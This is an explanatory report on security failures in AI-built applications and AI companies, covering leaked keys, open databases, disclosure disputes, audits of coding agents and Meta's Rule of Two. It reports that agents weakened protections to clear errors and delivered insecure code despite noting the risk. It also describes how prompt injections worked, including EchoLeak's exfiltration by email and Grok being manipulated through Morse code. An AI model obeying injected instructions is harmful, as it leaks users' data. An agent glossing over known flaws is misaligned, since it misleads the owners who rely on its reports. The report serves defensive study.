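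The researchers, Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, searched more widely than an ordinary scanner does, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025). They read old versions of files, logs of automated jobs and deleted copies of projects. They also searched the personal accounts of employees and contributors, and looked for types of AI service key that other scanners often miss.

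Some of the leaks could have done serious damage. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, left a key in plain text in a settings file for connectors. LangChain leaked keys to its own monitoring service. A company that Wiz doesn't name left a token in a deleted copy of a project, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models.

These companies are very different from a two-person startup. The ones that leaked were together worth more than $400 billion, and the list includes Anthropic. Wiz also did not scan a group of older or larger companies in the same way, so there is no rate to compare the 65% with.

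It would be hard to compare small and large companies by counting how many had a leak, because larger companies have more people who could post a secret by mistake. If every employee had a 1% chance of doing so, a company with 14 people would have about a 13% chance of at least one leak, and a company with 300 people about a 95% chance. Size isn't the only factor, since Wiz found a leak at a company with 14 members on GitHub and no public projects, but none at a company with 28 members and 60 public projects, which Wiz thinks probably manages its secrets well.

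Wiz, which sells security scanning, found that almost half of its warnings either failed to reach the company or got no response. This may be its most worrying result for small companies. Many companies had no official channel for such warnings. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly.

### EchoLeak and other failures at large companies

Microsoft has far more security staff than any startup, but it shipped an assistant that an attacker could exploit with a single email. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If Copilot later used that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it send out private data that was in the same prompt as the email. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak and called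 it "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, the attack had to get past two Microsoft defenses: a classifier trained to spot hostile text and a filter that removed links. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a longer version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. He argues that the weakness recurs wherever an application combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

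Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished patching it in May. The technology news site Windows Central reports that the flaw was in Copilot's standard settings and that, according to Microsoft, no attacker had obtained sensitive user data.

Large companies kept making mistakes in 2026. Staff at X and SpaceXSI left 24 of their own Grok-built applications open to strangers, and an attacker used a message in Morse code to get Grok to authorize a transfer of cryptocurrency. Money and staff evidently don't prevent these flaws. These cases don't show how common such flaws are, though, because researchers look hardest at products that millions of people use, and the press reports the flaws they find there. A similar flaw in the bicycle shop's assistant would probably never be reported.

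### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Startups and large companies differ in several ways that affect how many flaws a tester finds:

- **Size.** A larger company has more code and more people who can make a mistake, but it can also afford a security team.
- **Age.** Older products have had more time for outsiders to find and report flaws. They may also contain old code that nobody still understands.
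- **Funding.** A company that has raised $400 million can buy audits that a team of two can't.
- **Product type.** An assistant that reads email has more ways to fail than a page that displays opening hours.

None of the audits and scans covered so far adjusts for a company's size, age or funding, or compares startups with large companies that make the same kind of product. Kraishan comes closest by comparing connectors of similar size and age, but he measured the size of the code rather than the company. Deng and colleagues grouped applications by lines of code, which also doesn't indicate what kind of company owns them.

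A useful test would pair each startup's version of one type of product, such as a customer-service chatbot, with a large company's. The same testers would attack both for the same number of hours, if possible without knowing which was the startup's. Until someone does this, the belief that startups do worse rests on an argument about incentives.

### Buyers can't see security

Suppose two companies offer the bicycle shop a chatbot. One spent weeks on access checks and charges $60 a month, while the other skipped them and charges $40. In a demonstration, both chatbots find the customer's order and describe the right chain. The shop's owners can't see the difference in security, so they buy the cheaper one. If the careful company loses enough sales this way, it has to cut its spending on security or leave the market.

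Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

The argument depends on the seller knowing something the buyer doesn't. A car dealer usually does, but a founder whose product came from a coding model may have no idea that the orders table is open, and most people who build with Lovable have no technical background. Requiring sellers to disclose known flaws would do little here, because many could truthfully report that they knew of none. They would first need to test their products to find the flaws.

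There is good evidence that buyers can't see many of the security flaws in these products. Most of the access control flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues were in server code, which buyers can't read. The claim that products get worse as a result is plausible but untested in these data. The audits don't record who buys the products, so nobody can use them to check whether sellers with expert customers ship fewer flaws.

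### Launching first and repairing later

A company that hosts its own product can fix a flaw easily, because changing the code on its server updates the product for every customer at once. This makes it tempting to launch early and wait for someone to report problems.

Made-up figures can illustrate when this pays. Suppose a security review would cost the shop's chatbot supplier $8,000, including sales lost by launching later, and would cut the chance of a serious leak in the first year from 10% to 2%. A leak would cost the supplier $40,000 in refunds, legal fees and lost customers, and it would cost the people whose data leaked $160,000.

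| Who benefits from the review | Loss if there is a leak | Average saving from the review |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | $40,000 | $3,200 |
| The people in the database | $160,000 | $12,800 |
| Everyone together | $200,000 | $16,000 |

The review is worth twice its price when everyone's benefits are counted, but the supplier would lose $4,800 on average by paying for it. It would break even only if a leak cost it at least $100,000. Even an honest supplier would skip the review if it counted only its own costs. The figures also assume the supplier knows the odds, which few small companies do.

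Fixing flaws later also depends on someone finding the flaw and telling the company before a thief uses it. The company can close an open table in minutes, but that doesn't recover data that has already been copied.

One case from the chatbot plugins fits this account. The maker of the most popular plugin tightened its templates against free use of the chatbot, which had been costing its customers money, but did nothing about hostile reviews, which would mainly harm shoppers. Incentives may not fully explain the difference, though, because separating reviews from the rest of a page is also harder than changing a template.

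Wiz's findings count against the idea that companies neglect only the harm that falls on other people. If that were true, they would guard their own keys closely, because a thief who copies a key runs up the company's own bill. Yet the companies in Wiz's scan leaked keys to their own private models and training data. Lack of time or knowledge must explain part of the problem, and better incentives would not directly fix that part.

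### When privacy was a paid feature

Lovable has given a commercial reason for making projects public by default. In two statements on April 20, 2026, reprinted in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*, the company said it wanted people to browse each other's projects for ideas, because few people yet knew what the product could do. Anyone could see a "public" project's code and the conversation with the coding model, as well as the finished application.

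Until May 2025, Lovable users had to pay to make a project private. The company made new projects private by default in December 2025. It now accepts that many users reasonably thought "public" applied only to the published application.

Public projects advertised Lovable, and the restriction gave people a reason to upgrade. Lovable mentions only the advertising. Either way, the people who bore the risk had the least say in the setting and often didn't know it existed.

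### Who answers for an exposed application?

When outsiders find flaws in quickly built applications, the companies that supplied the tools usually point to whoever used them:

| Supplier | Problem | Where the supplier placed responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | Text-to-SQL could delete tables | Developers who use the feature |
| Lovable, 2025 | Sites had missing or weak row-level security | Customers who built the sites |
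| Replit, 2026 | Strangers could open applications with private data | Users, who choose between public and private |
| Base44, 2026 | Strangers could open applications with private data | Owners, who configured them |

Lovable's objection is on the public record, because the CVE entry that Intruder reproduces carries a "disputed" label.

The platforms defended themselves most fully in May 2026, after Red Access reported thousands of open applications. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that "Public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior", and that a user can change the setting with one click. Blake Brodie, who speaks for Base44 and its owner Wix, compared an open application to any other public web page. She adds in PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026) that turning off Base44's access controls is a deliberate step.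 In the same article, a Lovable spokesperson says that the company gives people what they need to secure an application, and that how the application is configured is "ultimately the creator's responsibility."

They also objected to the evidence. Masad said Red Access had given Replit 24 hours' notice before going to the press and no list of affected users. Wix argued that it was easy to make a fake application that seemed to hold real data, and thought two of the examples it had seen were test sites. WIRED, which first reported the research, could not confirm that all the data it viewed was real.

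Some of this is fair. A hosting company can't tell from the outside whether a florist meant to publish a price list, and blocking public pages would make the product useless. A platform also can't warn an owner whose application it can't identify.

Red Access replied that a few dozen owners had confirmed their data was exposed. It showed WIRED messages in which Base44 users thanked it for the warning. It also found that some of the tools made applications public by default, though they aren't named in the published accounts. Brodie's "deliberate" step applies to a product whose applications start out private, so she and Red Access could both be right about different services.

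The critics' best argument is about defaults. PPC Land cites an earlier run of leaks from Amazon's S3 storage service, in which companies including Verizon left files open to the public. Many security specialists partly blamed Amazon, because its confusing settings made the mistake easy. The security researcher Joel Margolis says that AI coding tools "do what you ask them to do", and that a marketing employee who has never heard of access control won't ask for it.

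The platform is also the only party that can fix the mistake for everyone at once. The bicycle shop's owners can correct their own table if they learn about the mistake. Their customers, whose addresses are in the table, can't inspect it, choose the host or read the CVE entry.

### What the platforms did next

After the 2025 flaw, Lovable added a security scanner. Matt Palmer, who reported the flaw and works for Lovable's rival Replit, said the scanner checked only whether a table had any row-level security rule, not whether the rule was right. backiee's *Bad Vibes Code*, a repost of a Futurism article, quotes him as saying that this gave users "a false sense of security". A rule that lets everyone read everything would pass such a check. His criticism dates from 2025 and may not apply to the current scanner.

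In July 2026, Lovable announced security scanning and a way to clean up abandoned applications for its business customers. It also described using groups of AI agents to attack its own systems and report only flaws they could prove. Cleaning up abandoned applications makes sense because nobody is left to notice a warning about them. Lovable did not include a before-and-after count of exposed applications in any of these announcements, though it could produce one more easily than anyone else.

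### How Lovable handled a report in 2026

The flaw in Lovable's own service, which let a free account read other users' projects, is a good test of how a young company deals with outsiders' reports. Wondrasek (2026), in *Lovable's 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability*, gives dates based on Lovable's account of the incident:

1. Lovable had changed its systems so that nobody else could read the conversations in public projects. On February 3, while reorganizing its permissions, it accidentally undid this change.
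2. On February 22, someone reported the problem through HackerOne, whose reviewers closed the report without passing it on.
3. On March 3, the researcher known as weezerOSINT filed another report, and the reviewers closed that too.
4. On April 20, weezerOSINT published the flaw. Lovable fixed it within two hours.

Most accounts say the flaw stayed open for 48 days, counting from March 3. The count is 57 days from the first report and 76 days from the change that caused the flaw.

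On the day of publication, Lovable first said that it had not suffered a data breach, that its documentation had been unclear, and that it showed the code of public projects intentionally. Later that day, it apologized for that reply and described the February mistake. It said the HackerOne reviewers had closed the reports because they thought outsiders were meant to see these conversations. In a later blog post quoted by Wondrasek, Lovable added that the reviewers were using "outdated internal documentation" that it had given them. HackerOne declined to comment.

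The researcher, weezerOSINT, gives a different account of March in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data* (2026), saying that Lovable accepted the report, added an ownership check for new projects and left existing ones exposed. The evidence is a test on two of the same developer's projects. Lovable refused a request for a project created in April 2026, but the same request for an older project returned all its source code. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* also reports that Lovable had fixed only new projects.

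That test result is consistent with both accounts. It could have come from a new check for new projects, or from the private default that Lovable had introduced in December, if the developer never changed it. If the researcher is right, Lovable understood the flaw and left its older customers exposed, whereas on Lovable's account nobody who could fix the flaw knew about it. HackerOne's records would probably show which account is correct.

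Lovable's first statement, that there was "no data breach," was also narrower than it sounded. It may be literally true, since no published account establishes that anyone stole data. But according to Wondrasek, the code that Lovable called intentionally public contained working credentials, including Supabase's secret key, which bypasses row-level security. Some owners had created their projects when the free plan offered no private option. Lovable later made all the older public projects private and says that projects already set to private were never affected, which some researchers dispute.

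Lovable took two hours to reverse a recent change, while Microsoft took four months to alter how an assistant handles outside text, so the difference in speed doesn't show that the startup cared more. Lovable had an official channel for security reports, which many of the companies Wiz contacted lacked, but the channel failed because the reviewers had the wrong description of what the product should do. Small companies change their products quickly, so their descriptions of what a product should do probably go out of date quickly.

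The episode doesn't seem to have put investors off Lovable. In August 2026, less than four months later, the company raised $400 million at a valuation of $13.3 billion, about twice its December 2025 valuation of $6.6 billion. Its value might have risen further without the incident, and a funding round is weak evidence about whether customers left. Still, founders who saw this would have little reason to think a public security failure ruins a fast-growing company.

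### Certificates as a signal

A trustworthy certificate could solve the bicycle shop's problem with the two chatbots, because the careful seller could show buyers what its extra spending achieved. The two that buyers see most often are SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

Some corporate buyers ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, says that AI startups lose sales because they don't have one. The claim comes from an advertising campaign by Scytale, which sells help with getting these reports, so it is weak evidence of how many sales are lost.

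A security certificate is useful to buyers only if careless companies find it harder to get than careful ones. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that Delve, a startup that automates compliance paperwork, had falsely convinced hundreds of customers that they met the standards. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer says Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny.

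Delve denies this. It says it doesn't issue the reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". Lovable, which online discussions had linked to the affair, said it was not a Delve customer. The allegations remain unproven in these accounts.

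*The Delve Scandal* (2026), published by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, reports that Delve claimed more than 1,500 customers, charged as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certificates, far less than traditional auditors, and has left Y Combinator. A low price doesn't prove that an audit was lax, since software can remove a lot of paperwork. But the company under audit pays for the audit and usually wants it done fast, so a strict auditor can lose business to a lenient one even without fraud.

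Even an honest SOC 2 report may not cover the flaws that matter most in these applications. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company reviews its staff's access to customer data every quarter without establishing that the order page checks whose order it is displaying. To find that out, a buyer has to ask for the results of a test on the product itself.

A newer standard, AIUC-1, is intended to address some of these problems. Lovable obtained the certificate in summer 2026. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes 51 requirements, covering areas such as secrets, secure defaults and human oversight, with quarterly attack tests by an outside party. The certifying body also underwrites the risk. If a certified agent fails in a way that the standard was written to rule out, a policy backed by Lloyd's of London covers its customers.

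Insurance changes the calculation in the chatbot supplier's example, because an insurer that pays for leaks has a reason to demand the $8,000 review. The size of the change depends on the policy's limits and exclusions. The certificate applies to Lovable's own platform, so someone who buys a booking system that a stranger built on Lovable would still have to check whether that system's tables are open.

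Lovable also gives every published application a security page that lists its active controls. The page helps buyers who would otherwise know nothing about the application's security, but an active control can still be faulty. The exam application, for example, had an access check, but the check was reversed and let strangers in.

### Which incentives predict flaws?

Default settings are the best-supported explanation. Claroc's scan of Grok-built applications and Padilla's tests of connectors both found that many were open where that was the default. Neither study compared these products with similar ones that had a safer default, so some might have been open anyway.

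The other incentives are plausible causes, but these studies haven't tested them. They include buyers who can't see flaws, the profit from launching early, harm that falls on other people, and certificates that are easy to get. None of the studies links a company's investors, customers, insurance or certificates to the number of flaws in its product.

Researchers could test the effect of defaults with existing data. Supabase tightened its settings for new tables during 2026, and the archive that Crissy Field searched covers Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. Researchers could compare projects whose tables were created in the weeks just before the change with those whose tables were created just after. The people building applications would hardly have changed in a month, so a sharp fall in open tables would be strong evidence that the default had caused many of the leaks.

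## Which development practices lead to fewer flaws?

Defaults can explain an open table, but they don't explain most flaws in AI-written applications, which are in code that an agent wrote. To learn how the 1,186 flaws in their audit got there, Deng and colleagues went back through each one. Two of them separately read the faulty code, the saved changes that introduced it and any comments nearby, and then compared their labels. They ended up with eight causes:

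| Cause | What happens | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule | The request doesn't mention a protection, and the agent leaves it out | 658 | 55.5% |
| Demo-oriented design | The design includes a shortcut that is good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| Incomplete change | The agent adds a protection in one place and misses others | 110 | 9.3% |
| Side effect of a fix | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
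| Step left to the user | The application is safe only if the owner does something the agent took for granted | 72 | 6.1% |
| Forgotten task | The agent marks a protection as unfinished, and nobody returns to it | 50 | 4.2% |
| Invented technical detail | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| Insecure instruction | The owner asks for something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% |

Breaking unstated rules is probably the most common source of flaws because it has no visible effect. For example, a page that doesn't check whose order it is displaying still displays the order.

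The other causes can make a project less safe as it grows. In one incomplete change, an agent added an API key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older functions open to anyone. In another project, Supabase kept rejecting a login, so the agent added a second login route with a user name and password written into the code. A third application saved backups of its database as files, and its owner published them on GitHub with the rest of the project. The backups contained users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

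Forgotten tasks are rare but dangerous. The reviewers rated 90% of them critical or high, compared with 58% of the flaws from unstated rules.

The researchers could seldom see what the owners had typed. They counted an insecure instruction only if it remained in the project's files or comments, so the count of nine is a minimum. Some of the 658 flaws attributed to owners not mentioning security may have resulted from unsafe requests.

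### Replaying 70 flaws

Deng and colleagues then tested which changes in development practice would have prevented the flaws. They picked 70 flaws, covering every cause except invented details, which are hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw appeared.

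The baseline setup gave GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, a short request like one a nonexpert would write. Seven other setups each changed one thing. The researchers tested every flaw three times in each of the eight setups, for 1,680 runs.

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
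| Agent also has a downloadable security checklist | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code and adding the checklist worked about equally well, with results that differed by two runs out of 210. The 70 flaws overrepresent rare causes, but weighting each cause by its frequency in the audit hardly changes the results, which become about 25% for the baseline, 8% for the production request and 42% for the detailed instructions.

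The poor result for detailed instructions is surprising, because careful specifications are standard advice. Deng and colleagues suggest, based on the agent's records of its work, that it followed the instructions literally and used less of its own judgment about security. None of the requests mentioned the protection being tested, so the result is a reason to be wary of long specifications that leave security out. It doesn't show that detail is harmful when the specification also covers security.

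Paying for the strongest model made no difference in this experiment, although the weakest model was clearly worse. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the experiment can't show whether they would do better.

Some causes of flaws persisted under every setup. Side effects of a fix recurred in 48% of baseline runs and still in 26% of runs with either of the two best setups. Forgotten tasks recurred in 29% of runs with or without the checklist.

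Repeating the same request three times also gave different results in 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, so a builder who gets a safe feature once can't count on getting one the next time.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent noted the risk in its record but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw. A code comment does not help an owner who never reads code, and Deng and colleagues recommend that agents be blocked from finishing a task while such a risk is unresolved.

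The replay measures only whether one known flaw came back. An agent that avoided it may have introduced a different one.

### Spelling out the security requirements

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, counted everything scanners reported. He wrote 100 specifications for small and medium web applications and had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build each one twice. One request described only the features, and the other added a fixed paragraph of security requirements, such as parameterized queries, hashed passwords and checks that users can reach only their own data.

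The paragraph cut the average number of findings per application from about 20 to between 13 and 14. After adjustment for tool, complexity and programming language, the reduction was 35%, and nearly the same for both tools. Most of the reduction came from settings that scanners detect easily, such as missing security headers. Nobody confirmed that the findings were exploitable. The drop in serious findings in the applications' own code, from 103 to 54, matters more.

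Total serious findings nevertheless rose from 301 to 398. The agents treated the requirements partly as features to build, and installed third-party packages to do so. The average number of directly installed packages per application rose from about three to more than six. Among specifications for JavaScript applications with no user accounts, 95% of the comparable pairs gained or kept a login or session package under the security request, compared with 45% without it. Known serious flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344, mostly because the applications used more packages.

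This revises a result from Andročec's earlier test of 12 programs, in which none of the applications with security requirements had a serious flaw. In the new figures, three packages accounted for all the serious package flaws that appeared only under the security request. The 67 applications that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1 serious package flaws, while the 12 that used equivalents without the same chain of supporting software had none. That second group is small, and the agents chose the packages themselves, so naming safe packages in the request is promising but untested.

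Security requirements can also break an application. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used BaxBench, which has a model write the server side of an application, checks that it works and then attacks it. Across three sets of runs, 70% of the working applications survived every attack when the prompt did not mention security, and 84% did when it included a reminder written to match the attacks. But the number of working applications fell from 73 to 58 with the reminder, so the number that were both working and secure barely changed (51 without it, 49 with it). Supplying requirements through a connector produced 58 applications that were both working and secure.

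Security instructions may also help less in an established project than in a new one. Andročec cites SusVibes, a test built on feature requests to existing open-source projects, in which the best agent's solutions were secure only 11.8% of the time and hints about the flaw didn't help. He argues that a security paragraph works best when the agent is still choosing the defaults. In Deng and colleagues' replay, however, agents also worked in existing projects, and a few extra words cut the flaws by more than half, which is evidence against a strict version of his claim. Those projects were young and AI-written, so the two findings could both be true.

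### Does building faster cause more flaws?

No published study appears to relate build time to the number of flaws in AI-written applications, although speed is the popular explanation for their insecurity. Deng and colleagues come closest. They report that the median project took 8.4 days and that two-thirds took 30 days or less, but they compare flaws only with the amount of code. They infer from the pace that short bursts of work leave no room for review.

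Longer projects could have fewer flaws because their owners have more time to notice mistakes, or more flaws because they accumulate code and give the agent more chances to make an incomplete change. Larger applications had more flaws in the audit, so a fair comparison of short and long projects would have to hold size constant. Deng and colleagues could make this comparison with the dates, sizes and flaw counts they already have for the 200 applications.

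Andročec's experiment is weak evidence that time is not the main factor. The security paragraph nearly doubled Claude Code's median build time, from 180 to 350 seconds, but increased Codex's by less than a third, from 129 to 168 seconds. Findings fell by about the same proportion for both. What the builder asked for seems to have mattered more than how long the agent spent, although a few minutes of an agent's time is a poor proxy for weeks of a founder's attention.

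### Who reviews the agent's code?

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that the experienced programmers it studied avoided building software just by describing what they wanted. It also describes a study of livestreamed sessions by Chou and colleagues, in which people kept repeating the same request, hoping for a better result. That habit is risky if security varies from run to run, because the builder stops at the first version that appears to work, whether or not it is secure.

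Other researchers have asked builders about their habits. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) combined interviews with posts from Reddit and LinkedIn, and *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed nonprogrammers, novices and professionals about how they check what an agent produces. These accounts can show what people do, but linking a habit to flaws in a product also requires auditing the product.

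Better evidence on review comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone examines before they become part of a project. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) searched pull requests for "security smells", patterns in code that suggest a weakness. It found smells in 2.9% of pull requests from AI coding agents, a lower share than in those from people. Compared with people's pull requests, the density of smells was slightly lower for Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, the same for Devin and slightly higher for Claude Code. All the differences were small. People wrote many of the projects, so these figures don't describe AI-written applications.

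In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) report a far higher figure, finding smells in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests. They concentrated on sensitive files and used a model as a judge, and 82.3% of the smells concerned the integrity of outside packages and tools, so the two percentages measure different things.

Their results on secrets are more useful to a small team. People working alongside the agents introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked credentials. Human and automated reviewers together missed 81.1% of the leaked credentials before the change was merged. Requiring a person to approve an agent's work would not have stopped most of these leaks.

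An automated reviewer can also reject a change for the wrong reason. In an example from *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a change let users open another project's data by supplying its identifier. The reviewer blocked the change, but the problem it reported was how the page displayed a secret. Fixing only that problem would have left the other project's data exposed. In a comparison on 12 flawed changes, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit and the researchers' own tool each blocked ten. CodeRabbit identified the actual flaw in four of those, and the researchers' tool did so in all ten. Twelve cases are too few to rank the tools reliably, but they show that the share of bad changes blocked can overstate how often a reviewer finds the actual flaw.

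### Changing the default instead of the builder

All of these practices depend on the builder knowing to ask, and many builders don't. The checklist in Deng and colleagues' replay worked as well as the best request, and because it was part of the agent's setup, a platform could load it for every user.

Supabase has gone further and changed what happens when nobody asks for anything. In a notice dated April 28, Supabase (2026) explains that each new table used to come with permission for both anonymous and logged-in visitors to read, add, change and delete rows. Only row-level security stood in the way. The company introduced the new behavior in stages:

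1. From April 28, owners could choose it when creating a project.
2. From May 30, it gradually became the default for new projects.
3. On October 30, the company was to extend it to new tables in every existing project.

Supabase now blocks the interface that browsers use from reaching a new table until someone explicitly grants access. It says it did this because people used to review each database change, but agents and scripts now create tables that nobody checks. According to Knight, the company is redesigning its product for agents that work without human involvement.

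Under the new default, a page fails if the agent that built it didn't set up access, which makes the mistake visible, whereas under the old default the page worked and the table was left open.

The agent could still expose data when it responds to the error. Supabase's error message includes a command that would clear the error, and in the company's own example that command lets anonymous visitors read the whole table. Supabase advises granting access, turning on row-level security and writing a rule together. An agent trying only to clear the error could grant access and skip the other two steps. That would be a "side effect of a fix", the kind of flaw that survived every setup in the replay experiment.

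Nobody appears to have published a count of open tables before and after the change. Earlier, gentler measures did not solve the problem. Supabase (2026) says it was already labeling exposed tables and emailing their owners by the end of 2025. UpGuard still found thousands of readable databases the following September, though there might have been more without the warnings.

Lovable checks applications when their owners publish them, and was already doing so in June 2025, according to its *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025). A year later, Lovable (2026) announced a faster scan, taking 10 to 15 seconds, that looks for missing row-level security and other database mistakes but not for flaws in the application's own code. A separate scan of two to four minutes looks for those, but it normally runs only when an owner starts it or a business customer schedules it.

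According to Lovable's current documentation, its quick scan reports access rules that let everyone in, which addresses the 2025 criticism that the scanner checked only whether a rule existed. Most owners can still publish with critical problems unresolved. Workspace administrators can block this, but Lovable blocks it by default only for new Enterprise workspaces. Replit has a similar scan and setting.

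A solo founder is therefore warned but not blocked. The quick scan also skips the places where most flaws are. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, 89% of flaws were in server or browser code and 11% in configuration, although some of the server flaws may have been flaws in database rules, which the scan would catch.

Letting the scanner remember owners' earlier decisions cut ignored findings by about 20%, the only effect Lovable has measured. That figure describes how owners respond to the scanner and doesn't show whether published applications have fewer flaws. Crissy Field's study found exposed email addresses on Lovable sites from a period when Lovable was already scanning, though some of the addresses were meant to be public.

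Researchers have measured the effect of better requests in controlled experiments, but such requests help only the people who make them. No one has measured how a changed default affects live applications, although it reaches everyone.

### The cost of finding flaws and of fixing them

A startup could also let its agent build freely and audit the result. Deng and colleagues' four automated auditors used 2.85 billion tokens and 128.47 hours of computing time on 200 applications, or about 14.25 million tokens and 39 minutes per application. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, auditing one application would cost about $29.

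That price covers searching for flaws but not sorting the reports. The auditors produced an average of 56 reports per application, and about six were left for the human reviewers, who confirmed more than nine in ten of them. An owner of one small application who has the right knowledge could judge perhaps half a dozen reports in an afternoon. An owner without that knowledge would have to hire someone, which would cost far more than the tokens.

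At a larger scale, the sorting and the repairs take over. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to search widely used software for flaws. The company publishes a running count for open-source projects, and Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
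| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws have a known patch, and nearly 4,500 do not. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. It also says human review is the bottleneck in the process.

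VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment of the same project. It counts only 217 fixes because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger instead of the dashboard's total. It says that after early September, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts some of the criticism but argues that some of it misreads Anthropic's numbers.

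The dashboard supports a milder version of this claim. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard in September, so about 208 more had arrived by November. Even by that count, the models found more than 50 new candidates for every new patch.

Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to matter less than they first appear. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

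The backlog only partly indicates what would happen at a startup. Glasswing searches mature software, and its reports go to maintainers who didn't ask for most of them. The bicycle shop's owners would audit their own small site, and they could ask their coding agent to fix a missing access check the same day.

The fix is less certain to work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password had two leading models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repair six serious flaws under many different conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and some passed the tests while leaving the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose complex flaws, however, and a missing check on an order number is much easier to repair. An owner can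 test that repair in a minute, without a model, by logging in as a second customer and requesting the first customer's order.

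## What does the record imply for giving agents wider access?

An owner who repairs an order page can confirm the repair by logging in as a second customer, but no similar test can show that an assistant will ignore every hostile email it might read. This limit matters more as a small company gives its assistant more to do. Suppose the bicycle shop has an assistant that looks up orders and now wants an agent that reads the shop's email, checks each customer's order, issues refunds and writes back. The same agent would then have access to private data, read text from strangers and act on the outside world.

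### Three properties that are dangerous together

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for such a design. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input, such as email from anyone.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
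- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

A new session starts with an empty prompt, so it contains nothing a stranger wrote earlier. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

The rule draws on Willison's warning, described earlier, about applications that combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Meta broadens the last property to include any change to a system, so it also covers an agent that deletes records or pays refunds without sending data anywhere.

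Meta's example is an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker's spam message tells it to collect private mail from the inbox and forward it. Removing any one property breaks the attack at a different point:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Where the attack stops | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The hostile text never reaches the model | Help with mail from everyone else |
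| B | It has no access to real mail or systems | The model has nothing worth stealing | Most of the reason for having it |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The stolen mail never leaves | Unattended replies to strangers |

In each case the attack fails even if the model follows every instruction in the spam. This makes the rule useful to a startup, which has no good way to judge how well a model resists prompt injection but can check which tools it has connected.

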